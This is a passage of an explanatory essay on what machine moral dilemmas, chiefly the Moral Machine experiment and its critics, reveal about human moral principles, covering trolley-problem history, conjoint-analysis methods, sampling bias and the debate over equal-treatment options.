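# What asking machines to decide moral dilemmas shows about human moral principles

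## Why put moral dilemmas to machines

A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option harms someone or leaves someone without help. Philosophers have long invented dilemmas to find out which moral principles people hold, and since the mid-2010s researchers have rewritten many of them around machines. In one, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill its own three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used this case to illustrate a website where visitors from around the world had made almost 40 million such decisions.

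The researchers wanted to know which rules for self-driving cars the public would accept, because they expected people to refuse cars whose rules they found repugnant. The answers also interest people who don't design cars, because they seem to show whether respondents think every life counts the same or the young come first. How much the answers show about this depends on how researchers ask the question and who answers it.

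### The trolley problem

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) observed that people have strong intuitions about particular cases but cannot easily see the principles behind them. To find those principles, she compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and he can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five others. Foot expected her readers to steer the tram towards the one man without hesitation, but to be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

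Since the two verdicts differ, the number of deaths alone cannot settle the matter. One possible explanation was the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic teaching that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it. The driver only foresees that a man will die, while the judge needs a man to die in order to save the five. Foot tested the doctrine on a case in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes will kill another patient who cannot be moved. Nobody intends that patient's death, yet making the gas still seems wrong. She concluded that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help five.

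Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). People often use the name for the single story of the tram, but Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, that the problem arises only from comparing two cases and asking why most people judge them differently when the harms are the same.

Thomson also found a case that Foot's answer did not fit. In the version made famous by *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), the driver has fainted and a bystander must choose between letting five people die and throwing a switch, which would kill one. The principle that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to throw the switch, but Thomson thought he may, so she gave the principle up. She still needed to explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need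 organs. She proposed that the bystander may act because he turns an existing threat from five people onto one, by means that do not themselves violate any of that one person's rights. The surgeon does not do this. Nor does someone who pushes a fat man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to stop it, because the push itself violates the man's rights. This exemption fitted the cases, but Thomson admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should contain it.

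This is the classic form of inference from verdicts to principles, and it has two weak points. First, the verdicts came from the philosopher and the people she happened to ask, and they were less uniform than the essays suggest. Foot thought that a doctor with a scarce drug must save five patients who each need a little of it rather than one who needs it all. Her colleague Elizabeth Anscombe, replying in the same journal, felt "a curious disagreement" and argued that a doctor who gives the whole supply to the one patient wrongs nobody. Second, verdicts can change over time. Thomson later denied that the bystander may throw the switch, a change that Kamm (2024) traces to her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley". A survey of millions of people largely corrects the first weakness but does not address the second.

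### What a machine adds

A human driver who swerves into someone has had perhaps a second to react, and most people would excuse a bad choice made in panic. The people who decide how a self-driving car responds have time to think. Nyholm and Smids note in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that collisions are sometimes unavoidable, so somebody has to program the car's response in advance. Engineers may also train the response from examples, though crashes are rare enough that good examples are scarce. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined programming such a choice in advance well before self-driving cars were on the road. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls her 1996 example of an ambulance that somebody must preprogram either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hits pedestrians on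 the way, or never to do so.

A programmed response also covers every similar case, and people can learn of it and adapt. An essay in Zócalo Public Square gives the example of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths by 22 to 42 percent. A car that must hit one of two riders might do least harm by hitting the one with the helmet. But if that choice became a rule, riders who knew it would have a reason not to wear helmets. Because the question about the car is about a policy and the one about Thomson's bystander is about a single act, a person could answer them differently without contradiction.

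Several critics doubt that the car will ever face the choice. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* draws on vehicle dynamics to argue that a real car's best option is simply to make the best emergency stop it can, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* contains the complaint that the trolley problem hinders understanding of how such cars work. Awad and colleagues answer that people need to agree on a solution beforehand, however rare the cases are. That reply is weak if an emergency stop removes the dilemma. But the critics' point counts much less against using the answers to study people than against using them to program cars, since Foot's tram was a device for thinking about abortion and did not need to be realistic about trams.

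### Who answers, and whose principles

Researchers have brought machines into dilemmas in three quite different arrangements, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

In the simplest studies, people say what a machine should do. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) asked participants for the most moral way to program a car, and they preferred a car that would kill its passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians. Such answers can reveal respondents' own principles, or only the principles they want machines to follow, which may differ from the ones they live by.

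Sometimes researchers go further and turn people's answers into the machine's rule. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual driving study whose framework was meant to provide a basis for the algorithms of real cars. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) points out that three of the Moral Machine paper's authors were soon proposing a voting-based system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating opinions, although one of them had called the project's original purpose purely descriptive. The resulting rule depends on both the respondents and the designers, who decide whom to ask, which features of a case to record and how to combine conflicting answers. If 60 percent of voters want the car to spare the younger person and 40 percent think age is irrelevant, a car that follows a simple majority vote will spare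 the younger person every time, and the view of the 40 percent will not affect its behaviour.

Large language models (AI systems trained on text that produce written answers) have also made it possible to put moral dilemmas to the machine directly. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) describes the three elderly pedestrians and the three passengers in words and asks the model to choose. The model's answers are evidence about the model, and they derive from text that people wrote and any further training by its developers. They may resemble some group's views, but one has to check them against what people in that group think. A regularity in the answers also may not count as a principle.

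The wording of the request can change what the answer is evidence of. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website. The dilemma is the same kind as before, but the model is now simulating a person's answer, so researchers can mark it right or wrong by comparing it with what people chose.

### Two principles that conflict

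Foot and Thomson kept their victims nearly anonymous. Readers learn that five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, but not how old they are. Thomson allowed that the victims' identities could matter, since the five might be Mafia members who dressed as workmen and tied the one man to the track. But she set such possibilities aside with the phrase "other things being equal". The machine dilemmas reintroduce the victims' identities by specifying ages, sexes, occupations and even body shapes, and so they test a principle that the older cases mostly took for granted.

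Impartiality across lives is the principle that each person's life counts the same, whatever their age, sex, status or nationality. Age-based priority is the principle that a younger person should be saved before an older one, other things being equal. The two principles conflict when a car must hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old who differ only in age. The car should spare the 20-year-old under age-based priority, but under impartiality the age difference gives no reason to spare either, and a coin toss would be a good way to decide. Supporters of age-based priority usually appeal to the years that a young person stands to lose. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age in 2017.

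Impartiality does not by itself require anyone to save the larger number. Most people who count lives equally also add them up, but Thomson mentions the philosopher John Taurek, who might toss a coin even between saving one person and saving five. Anscombe, too, saw no duty to rescue the larger group, though she condemned a rescuer who picks the rich over the poor out of low regard for the poor. A respondent who always saves the larger group, whatever its members' ages, is therefore relying on both impartiality and a willingness to add up lives.

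### From a verdict to a principle

Suppose someone decides that the car with failed brakes should stay on course, killing the three elderly pedestrians. We cannot infer her reason from this decision, because several reasons would lead to it. Each group contains two males and one female, so her reason cannot be the number or sex of the victims. But she may have wanted to save the boy, to favour people who had not broken the law, or to protect the car's passengers, or she may have disliked the idea of making the car swerve.

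Researchers separate the possible reasons for a choice by varying the features over many cases and looking for a pattern. If a participant spares the younger side whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether or not they are crossing legally, age evidently affects her choices. But the pattern only describes her choices. She may not know about it, and she might be dismayed to learn of it. For example, a person can spare doctors more often than homeless people over many quick decisions and sincerely deny that a doctor's life is worth more.

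A person endorses a principle if she would accept it when it is stated in general terms and she has had time to consider its implications. Thomson's essays show how much work this takes. She tried a principle on new cases, dropped it when it failed, and eventually revised one of the verdicts too. People don't do this work when they click through a series of pictures. For this reason, Nyholm reports, the philosopher John Harris argues that society should settle matters of life and death by slow moral and legal deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoon-like scenes.

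A principle may be mistaken even if people endorse it. LaCroix argues that engineers who grade a machine by its agreement with survey answers are treating a fact about opinion as a fact about ethics. He thinks a philosophical dilemma supports only a conditional conclusion, that if a person has certain intuitions, then a certain distinction explains them. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to deriving a car's rule from votes. But someone who wants to know what people believe is looking for the fact about opinion, and the difficulty is measuring it well.

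Much of that difficulty comes from the form of the question. A forced choice offers two options and no way to answer "equal" or "undecided". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a dilemma for language models in which a car will kill either a large woman, a female executive, a female doctor and a girl, or a large man, a male executive, a male doctor and a boy. All eight are pedestrians, and the model must answer only "Case 1" or "Case 2". Anyone who thinks sex is irrelevant to whose life should be saved cannot say so, and can only choose based on whether the car swerves.

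The effect on the results can be large. Imagine 100 respondents who all believe that the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old have an equal claim. If they toss coins, the totals will be close to even. If they all break the tie out of a slight sympathy for the young, the 20-year-old will win 100 to 0, the same result as if all 100 firmly believed in age-based priority. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format had a similar effect in the Moral Machine, making respondents appear to want unequal treatment.

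The answers are also stated preferences, meaning that researchers infer them from what people choose in hypothetical cases, not from what they do in real ones. These can differ. According to LaCroix, surveys find that a vast majority of people say they would throw the switch in the trolley case. In 2017 the YouTube presenter Michael Stevens placed seven people, one at a time, in what they took to be a working railway control room and showed them footage of a train heading toward five workers. Five of the seven did not throw the switch. Seven people are too few to support any estimate, and pressure distorts conduct, so freezing in front of a switch doesn't show that someone has a principle against using it. When somebody is writing a rule at a desk, months before any accident, calm answers to hypothetical cases may be more relevant than conduct under pressure.

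## The Moral Machine experiment

Before the Moral Machine, surveys typically tested one preference at a time, or a simple combination of two or three. But accidents can differ in many ways at once, and a dozen preferences combine into millions of possible scenarios. Awad and colleagues wanted to study nine preferences together and compare countries, which would take far more respondents than a conventional survey could recruit. They therefore built a website, which they called a "serious game", and hoped it would go viral. It went live in June 2016, and by late December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it.

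### How the game worked

A user saw two drawings of the same accident. In one, a self-driving car killed a group of one to five characters and spared a second group. In the other, it did the reverse. The user clicked on a drawing to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and could not answer that both groups had an equal claim. The 20 possible characters included a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A written description appeared only if the user asked for it.

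Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve concerned six traits, with two dilemmas for each: age (young or elderly), sex, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of characters. The other dilemma was entirely random. For the 12, the program also randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car or both were on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These three circumstances and the six traits are the study's nine factors.

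The 12 structured dilemmas came from a pool of about 26 million, so a user almost never saw the same one twice. The average user made about 17 decisions, only two or three of them about age. Awad and colleagues therefore learned a great deal about users as a group but very little about any individual user.

At the end of a session, the website showed users which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with other people's. Users could share this summary, which helped the game spread. In an optional survey, 492,921 people answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion.

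### How choices become effects

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features of the options at once and estimates how each affects the choice. They measured the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of being spared when one feature changes and the others vary as the survey design specifies. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) had proposed the AMCE in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* for studying political choices, such as a vote between candidates who differ in several ways. They showed that researchers can estimate it from a fully randomised survey without assuming a formula for how people weigh the features.

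To measure the effect of age, the analyst takes every dilemma in which one group is young and the other elderly, and subtracts the share in which respondents spared the elderly group from the share in which they spared the young group. Because the program assigned the circumstances at random, over millions of decisions young groups were in the car's path about as often as elderly groups, and crossed illegally about as often. These circumstances therefore cannot explain why respondents spared one age group more often than the other.

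The difference was 0.49. Respondents had to spare exactly one of the two groups each time, so the two shares also add up to 1:

p(young) + p(elderly) = 1

p(young) − p(elderly) = 0.49

Adding the two lines gives 2 × p(young) = 1.49, so p(young) = 0.745. In 1,000 such dilemmas, respondents would spare the young about 745 times and the elderly about 255 times. The AMCE would be 0 if respondents spared both equally often and 1 if they always spared the young.

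Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the method, notes that an AMCE averages over the other features of the option, the features of the competing option, and the respondents. The survey's design determines how the first two averages are taken, and this can change the result a great deal. In a standard conjoint survey, the program draws the two options independently, so a young group would face another young group about half the time, and age could not decide between them. People with the same preferences as the Moral Machine's users would then spare young groups in about 62 percent of their dilemmas and elderly groups in about 38 percent. The AMCE would be about 0.25 instead of 0.49.

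Awad and colleagues checked for several possible distortions in their estimates. The effects held regardless of the order of the scenarios and which outcome appeared on the left of the screen. The direction and order of the effects also stayed the same when the analysis included only each person's first complete session, before they had seen a summary. The effects were larger among people who opened the written descriptions, so confusion about the drawings, if anything, made the preferences look weaker than they were.

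### What respondents preferred

Each of the nine comparisons showed a preference for one side. The table lists these preferences from strongest to weakest, with the differences Awad and colleagues found between countries.

| Comparison | Respondents more often spared | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More or fewer characters | More characters | Stronger in individualistic countries |
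| Young or elderly | The young | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal or illegal crossing | People crossing legally | Similar in all three clusters |
| Higher or lower social status | Higher status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Fit or large | The fit | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Women or men | Women | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
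| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians | Similar in all three clusters |
| Staying on course or swerving | Whoever was safe if the car stayed on course | Differs between clusters |

The top three effects are much larger than the rest, and Awad and colleagues suggested treating them as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. They thought the bottom two were too weak to matter much for policy. The preference for sparing more characters grew stronger as the difference in numbers increased. The researchers estimated the effects of one, two, three and four additional characters, and the headline figure is close to the effect of two.

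They also ranked the individual characters. They used about a million decisions in which a character appeared alone, and compared each character's chance of being spared with that of an ordinary adult man or woman. A baby in a stroller ranked first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The girl's chance was 0.15 higher than an adult's. This is much smaller than 0.49 partly because the comparison is with an ordinary adult rather than an elderly person. Doctors, athletes and executives came next. Near the bottom, the homeless person ranked above the old man and the old woman, and only the dog, the criminal and the cat ranked lower, in that order.

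Moral principles are hard to derive directly from the ranking. Many people would defend giving priority to children, but hardly anyone would defend as a principle that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's, or that a fit man should live and a fat one die. Yet the experiment provides the same kind of evidence for all of these preferences, which differ only in strength. Awad and colleagues didn't recommend that policymakers adopt any preference just because the public held it, though they warned of a backlash when a car sacrifices children. Someone who accepts the age effect as a principle and dismisses the status effect as a prejudice may well be right, but needs grounds other than the choices people made in the experiment.

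### Differences between countries

The website recorded each user's location, so Awad and colleagues could calculate nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for every country. They kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and rescaled each AMCE to show how far a country lay above or below the average. They then grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups.

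The countries formed three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries each form a subgroup within it. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence. Language doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The same clusters appeared when the researchers analyzed only responses from people who never opened the written descriptions, and Spain grouped with Portugal and other European countries rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

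The clustering uses rescaled scores, so readers can easily overstate the contrast between clusters. A low score for the Eastern cluster means that its respondents favoured the young less than respondents elsewhere did, not that they favoured the elderly.

Awad and colleagues then compared the countries' preferences with measures of their cultures and institutions. Respondents in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. In collectivistic countries, which emphasise respect for older people, the preference for saving the young was weaker. Respondents in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. Respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly where incomes were more unequal, and were more inclined to spare women where women had better prospects of health and survival. Respondents in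 countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones.

The rank correlations behind these statements lie between 0.29 and 0.50. These are substantial for national averages on such different subjects, but even a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in countries' ranks. The estimates are also rough for the countries with the fewest respondents. If 101 people each finish one session, they answer 202 age dilemmas in total, and chance alone could move an AMCE near 0.49 by about 0.12 in either direction.

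The cause of the correlations is less clear. Awad and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the link between inequality and status but do not try to decide between them. People who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences, or a country's attitude to equality may shape both its income distribution and its citizens' answers. In either case, the answers partly reflect the respondents' society, which is a reason to hesitate before treating them as considered principles.

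### Who the volunteers were

The Moral Machine's participants were internet users who came across the site and chose to play, rather than a sample selected by researchers. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic information, 27 percent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This group was a minority of the 2.3 million participants, so the makeup of the whole is uncertain.

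A large sample does not correct for self-selection. The standard error of the age effect, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is just 0.0008. But if people who enjoy such games favour the young more than people who avoid them do, the estimate will be too high by the same amount however many people play.

Awad and colleagues tried to correct for the imbalance among their American respondents by post-stratification, which gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If women were a quarter of the respondents but half the population, for example, each woman's answers would have a weight of two and each man's a weight of two-thirds. The researchers weighted their data to match a government survey on gender, age, income and education. After weighting, all the effects kept their direction and order except the small preference concerning pedestrians and passengers.

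Reweighting can correct only for differences associated with the traits used in the weights. It increases the influence of the older women who played the game, but these women chose to visit a website about whom a car should kill, and they may not think like older women who would not have played. The check also did not cover other countries. In places where few people are online, the volunteers could be even less typical of the population.

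Some further evidence suggests that the sample's makeup did not produce the main results. Awad and colleagues split the survey respondents in two by each of the six characteristics and found all nine preferences in the same direction in every half. Older and younger respondents both favoured the young, so young people favouring their own age group cannot fully explain the age effect. No characteristic changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. The most notable differences were that men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were slightly more inclined to spare humans over pets.

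The researchers were also reassured by the clusters, which resemble an established map of the world's cultures. This is good evidence that people were not clicking at random, since noise would not reproduce such a map. It is weaker evidence that the size of any preference is right. If the volunteers in every country overstated the general public's preference for the young by 0.1, every country's figure would be too high, but the differences between countries would be the same, and so would the clusters. The Moral Machine is therefore weaker evidence for the figure of 0.49 than for the finding that respondents in France favour the young more than respondents in Japan do.

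Awad and colleagues said that policymakers should not treat the data as definitive. They added that the sample arguably resembled the tech-savvy people likely to buy the first driverless cars. That resemblance may reassure manufacturers, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what people in general believe.

### What an average can hide

Even with a perfect sample, a positive AMCE would not show that most people hold the preference. The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this point about election surveys, and a small invented example shows that it applies to crashes too.

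Five people judge three dilemmas, each between a young pedestrian and an elderly one. Three care most about traffic law. They spare whoever is crossing legally, and if the law doesn't settle the matter, they spare the elderly person out of respect. The other two always spare the young person.

| Dilemma | The three who put the law first | The two who put youth first | Votes for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
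| Only the young person is crossing legally | Young | Young | 5 of 5 |
| There is no crossing signal | Elderly | Young | 2 of 5 |
| Only the elderly person is crossing legally | Elderly | Young | 2 of 5 |

The young receive 9 of the 15 votes, or 60 percent, and the elderly receive 40 percent, so the AMCE is 0.20 in favour of the young. But three of the five people would spare the elderly pedestrian when the two pedestrians differ only in age. The average favours the young because the other two people spare the young pedestrian whatever the law says, while the majority's preference for the elderly is too weak to override the law.

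The AMCE in this example also depends on the mix of dilemmas. If the designer removed the crossing signals from all three, the young would receive only 40 percent of the votes, and the AMCE would change from 0.20 to −0.20 although nobody had changed their mind. Imai therefore warns researchers not to give every feature equal frequency without a justification. The mix makes no difference if a feature's effect does not depend on the other features, but in moral dilemmas this is often doubtful. People might favour a child over an adult by a wide margin when both are crossing legally and by a narrow one when the child has run into the road against a red light.

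Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto accept that the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, but they defend this as an advantage in studying elections. Candidates nearly always differ in several ways at once, so a preference that voters hold only weakly will rarely affect whom they vote for, however many voters share it. Counting the people who hold it would exaggerate its importance. The AMCE gives the average effect of a feature on a candidate's share of the vote, which is usually what election researchers want to know. According to Imai, both sides are right about what the AMCE measures, and their only real disagreement is about which quantity is useful for a given purpose.

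The defence is convincing for elections but does not carry over well to the Moral Machine. Researchers can give the invented candidates in a survey the same mix of features as real ones, so that the AMCE describes a real contest. The Moral Machine's dilemmas do not resemble any known population of crashes. The AMCE also does not show how many people believe in age-based priority, which is what someone asking whether people believe in it wants to know.

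Quite different populations can produce an effect of 0.49. In one, every respondent leans towards the young and spares them 74.5 percent of the time. In another, 49 percent of respondents always spare the young, while the other 51 percent, a narrow majority, believe in impartiality across lives, so they ignore age and toss a coin. The coin-tossers spare the young half the time, so the total is again 49 + 25.5 = 74.5 percent.

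The two age dilemmas in each session offer a way to tell these populations apart. If everyone spares the young with a probability of 0.745, about 38 percent of users will spare the young once and the elderly once. In the population with the coin-tossers, only about 26 percent will. Anyone can run this check, because Awad and colleagues released the decisions with an anonymous code for each user. The check would still miss impartial people who always break ties in favour of the young.

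*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data at the level of individuals, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's own choices. The model gives each option a score based on its features, and the chance that an option is chosen over another is its score divided by the sum of the two. Fitting the model estimates how much weight a person's choices place on each feature. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour and differed over how much. Moral Machine participants also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each person's weights are estimated from just 13 choices in a single session. But it is compatible with the finding that men and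 women, or believers and non-believers, lean the same way on average, because each of these groups can contain many people who lean the other way.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by the distance between their nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and those of the Moral Machine's users. A model could match this human average without resembling any actual person.

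How strongly people object also matters for rules. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, point out that a count of supporters cannot distinguish scattered, mild objections from the strong objection of a cohesive minority. They propose letting minorities block options in proportion to their size. Under their basic rule, a quarter of the voters could block an option if all of them disapproved of it and ranked more than three quarters of the options above it. A policy of sparing the young with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 might pass or fail this test, depending on how strongly its opponents object.

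### Certain deaths and known victims

In every Moral Machine dilemma, the user knows who will die and exactly what kind of person each victim is. Awad and colleagues admitted that this certainty was technologically unrealistic but said they needed it to keep the project manageable. A real car would have only probabilities for whether it would crash, what injuries would result and what its sensors had detected.

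The simplification matters because people's preferences about certain deaths don't settle what they would want under risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024) give an example in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Someone who wants to minimise harm will clearly prefer the certain death of one person to the certain death of two, but it is less clear that she must prefer a one-in-two risk of one death to a one-in-three risk of two deaths. The first risk has the lower expected number of deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but it is also more likely to kill somebody, and she could reasonably give weight to that.

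One reply is that if the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions will happen, and how the cars behave will determine who the victims are. This is a fair reason to think the ethical question is real, even though few cars will ever face a dilemma. Krügel and Uhl object that this reply leaves out the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how bad it would be.

In a December 2021 study, 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and region, each saw one picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. They could move the car sideways through 99 positions. The overall chance of a collision was very small, and it was lowest when the car was in the middle. Moving the car towards one side made a collision on that side more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Some participants imagined riding in the car,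 while for others it was empty.

When the vehicles on each side carried one passenger each, participants placed the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one carried more people, they moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer, which they would not have done if they cared only about avoiding collisions. The shift was moderate. With an empty self-driving car between vehicles carrying five passengers and one, the fitted line places the car only about ten positions from the centre. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

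A moderate shift does not mean that people care less about numbers than the Moral Machine's users did. Suppose that the chance of hitting a vehicle at distance d is k × e^(−ad), where k and a are constants, and that the self-driving car is empty. With n₁ people in the vehicle on one side and n₂ in the vehicle on the other, the expected number of deaths is

n₁ × k × e^(−ad₁) + n₂ × k × e^(−ad₂).

The total gap d₁ + d₂ is fixed, so this sum is smallest when d₁ − d₂ = ln(n₁/n₂) / a. A person who counts every life equally and adds them up will therefore move the car some way from the larger group, and somewhat further as the imbalance grows, but not right up against the smaller group. The principle leads to this compromise when deaths are only a risk, but in a forced choice between certain deaths, it would lead the same person to save the larger group every time.

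The two kinds of study also provide different information. A forced choice shows which of two outcomes a person thinks is worse, and the AMCE shows how often a crowd agrees. Someone programming how far a car stays from other vehicles needs to know how much worse one outcome is than the other. Krügel and Uhl cite patents by Google and its sister company Waymo that describe cars that multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The AMCE of 0.49 does not measure the size of a harm, so it does not mean that a young person's death is 49 percent worse than an old person's.

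Risk of injury can also affect answers. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices depended in important ways on the risk of injury they perceived. Studies that find people favour the larger group therefore need to describe the danger each side faced.

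Krügel and Uhl varied the number of people in the vehicles but not their ages, so their results cannot show whether people would want a car to leave more room for a child than for a pensioner. Uncertainty about the victims makes the question harder. Participants in the Moral Machine knew which characters were children, whereas a car might estimate from its sensors a 60 percent chance that a small figure at the roadside is a child. A person who would always save a known child before a known adult could still object to a car that endangers an adult because of a guess.

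## What changes when people may choose equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine could not answer that two groups had an equal claim to be spared. In April 2019, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray of the University of North Carolina began running surveys that allowed this answer. They published the results in *Nature* in March 2020 as a criticism of the experiment, alongside a reply from the Moral Machine's researchers. The exchange and the studies that followed it lead to different conclusions about sex, social status and age.

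### Bigman and Gray's three studies

For their main study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, roughly matching each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 2,352. Participants answered eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except the choice between humans and pets. The questions asked about general policies rather than particular crashes. For example, one asked whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men.

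Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 1,129 people in the first group had to pick a side. The 1,223 in the second could also choose an equality option, meaning that the car should treat the two sides alike. In the first group, 87.7 percent saved women, while 97.9 percent of the second group chose the equality option.

When the choice was between children and elderly people, 77.3 percent also chose equality, 22.2 percent chose to save the children and 0.5 percent chose to save the elderly (study's supplementary tables, cited in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*). In the group without the equality option, 96.1 percent chose to save the children.

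Since the groups were random, they should have held much the same views, so the difference between them shows what people who favour equality do when they cannot say so. Assume that the 22.2 percent who chose children over equality would also choose children if they had to pick a side. The rest of the 96.1 percent must then come from people who prefer equality:

(96.1 − 22.2) / 77.3 ≈ 0.96

About 96% of the people who wanted equal treatment would therefore save the children if they had to choose, which makes them seem to believe that younger people should take priority.

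The equality option in this study was flawed because it alone did not mention killing, so some people may have chosen it thinking nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the questions with 843 Americans from an online panel. In the new equality option, the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", and likewise for the other traits. Support for ignoring the trait was 92.6 percent for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for status, but only 61.1 percent for age. The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who were crossing legally. This makes sense if respondents thought people who cross illegally are partly responsible for the danger, in a way that people are not responsible for their age.

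In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only the structure of the situation, for example by saving more people rather than fewer. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9 percent of the votes. This result is weaker evidence about age than about personal features in general, because respondents had to accept or reject all the features together. Someone who wanted cars to save children but strongly objected to cars favouring executives would probably have voted with the majority.

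Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that makes users choose between black and white people. The totals could show a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. They argue the same about bias by sex, age or class. The comparison is persuasive as a warning about forced choices but less persuasive about age, because many people will openly defend saving a child first.

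### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that their users had no way to state a preference for equality, but they raised several objections to the alternative.

They first suggested that the original equality option could be described just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They also noted that when Bigman and Gray changed the wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The new wording probably explains some of this drop, but the participants were also different. The main study used matched samples from two countries, while the repeat used a convenience sample of Americans with an average age of 35. Even so, most people in the repeat wanted the car to ignore age.

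Their next objection was that isolated questions do not make people weigh priorities against each other. A respondent can say that age should not matter and that people who cross legally should come first, without having to choose between a child who has run into the road and a pensioner crossing on green. The Moral Machine forced users to make such choices. This is a real advantage for finding out which of two considerations matters more to people, but it helps little in finding out whether they think a consideration should count at all.

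Awad and colleagues also argued that users who thought the car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Every dilemma involved at least two factors, so these users could have decided by another one, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done this, the results would have shown no overall preference for the young.

The figures for sex give this argument some support. When Bigman and Gray's respondents could choose only on the basis of sex, they favored women over men by about 75 percentage points. In the Moral Machine, where other features were available, the gap was only 12 points. Many people who use sex to break a tie seem to ignore it when they have another reason to choose. The gap for age was about half as large in the Moral Machine (49 points) as in Bigman and Gray's forced question (92 points), but it was still large. These comparisons are rough because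 the two sets of respondents were different. We also can't infer from them how many of the users behind the remaining 49 points believed in age-based priority, because ignoring a child in the picture takes deliberate effort, which users weren't asked to make.

### The slider data

The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After their 13 decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Users could move it towards the side they wanted to save, or put it in the middle to treat both alike. The midpoint had no verbal label, so loaded wording could not make it more or less attractive.

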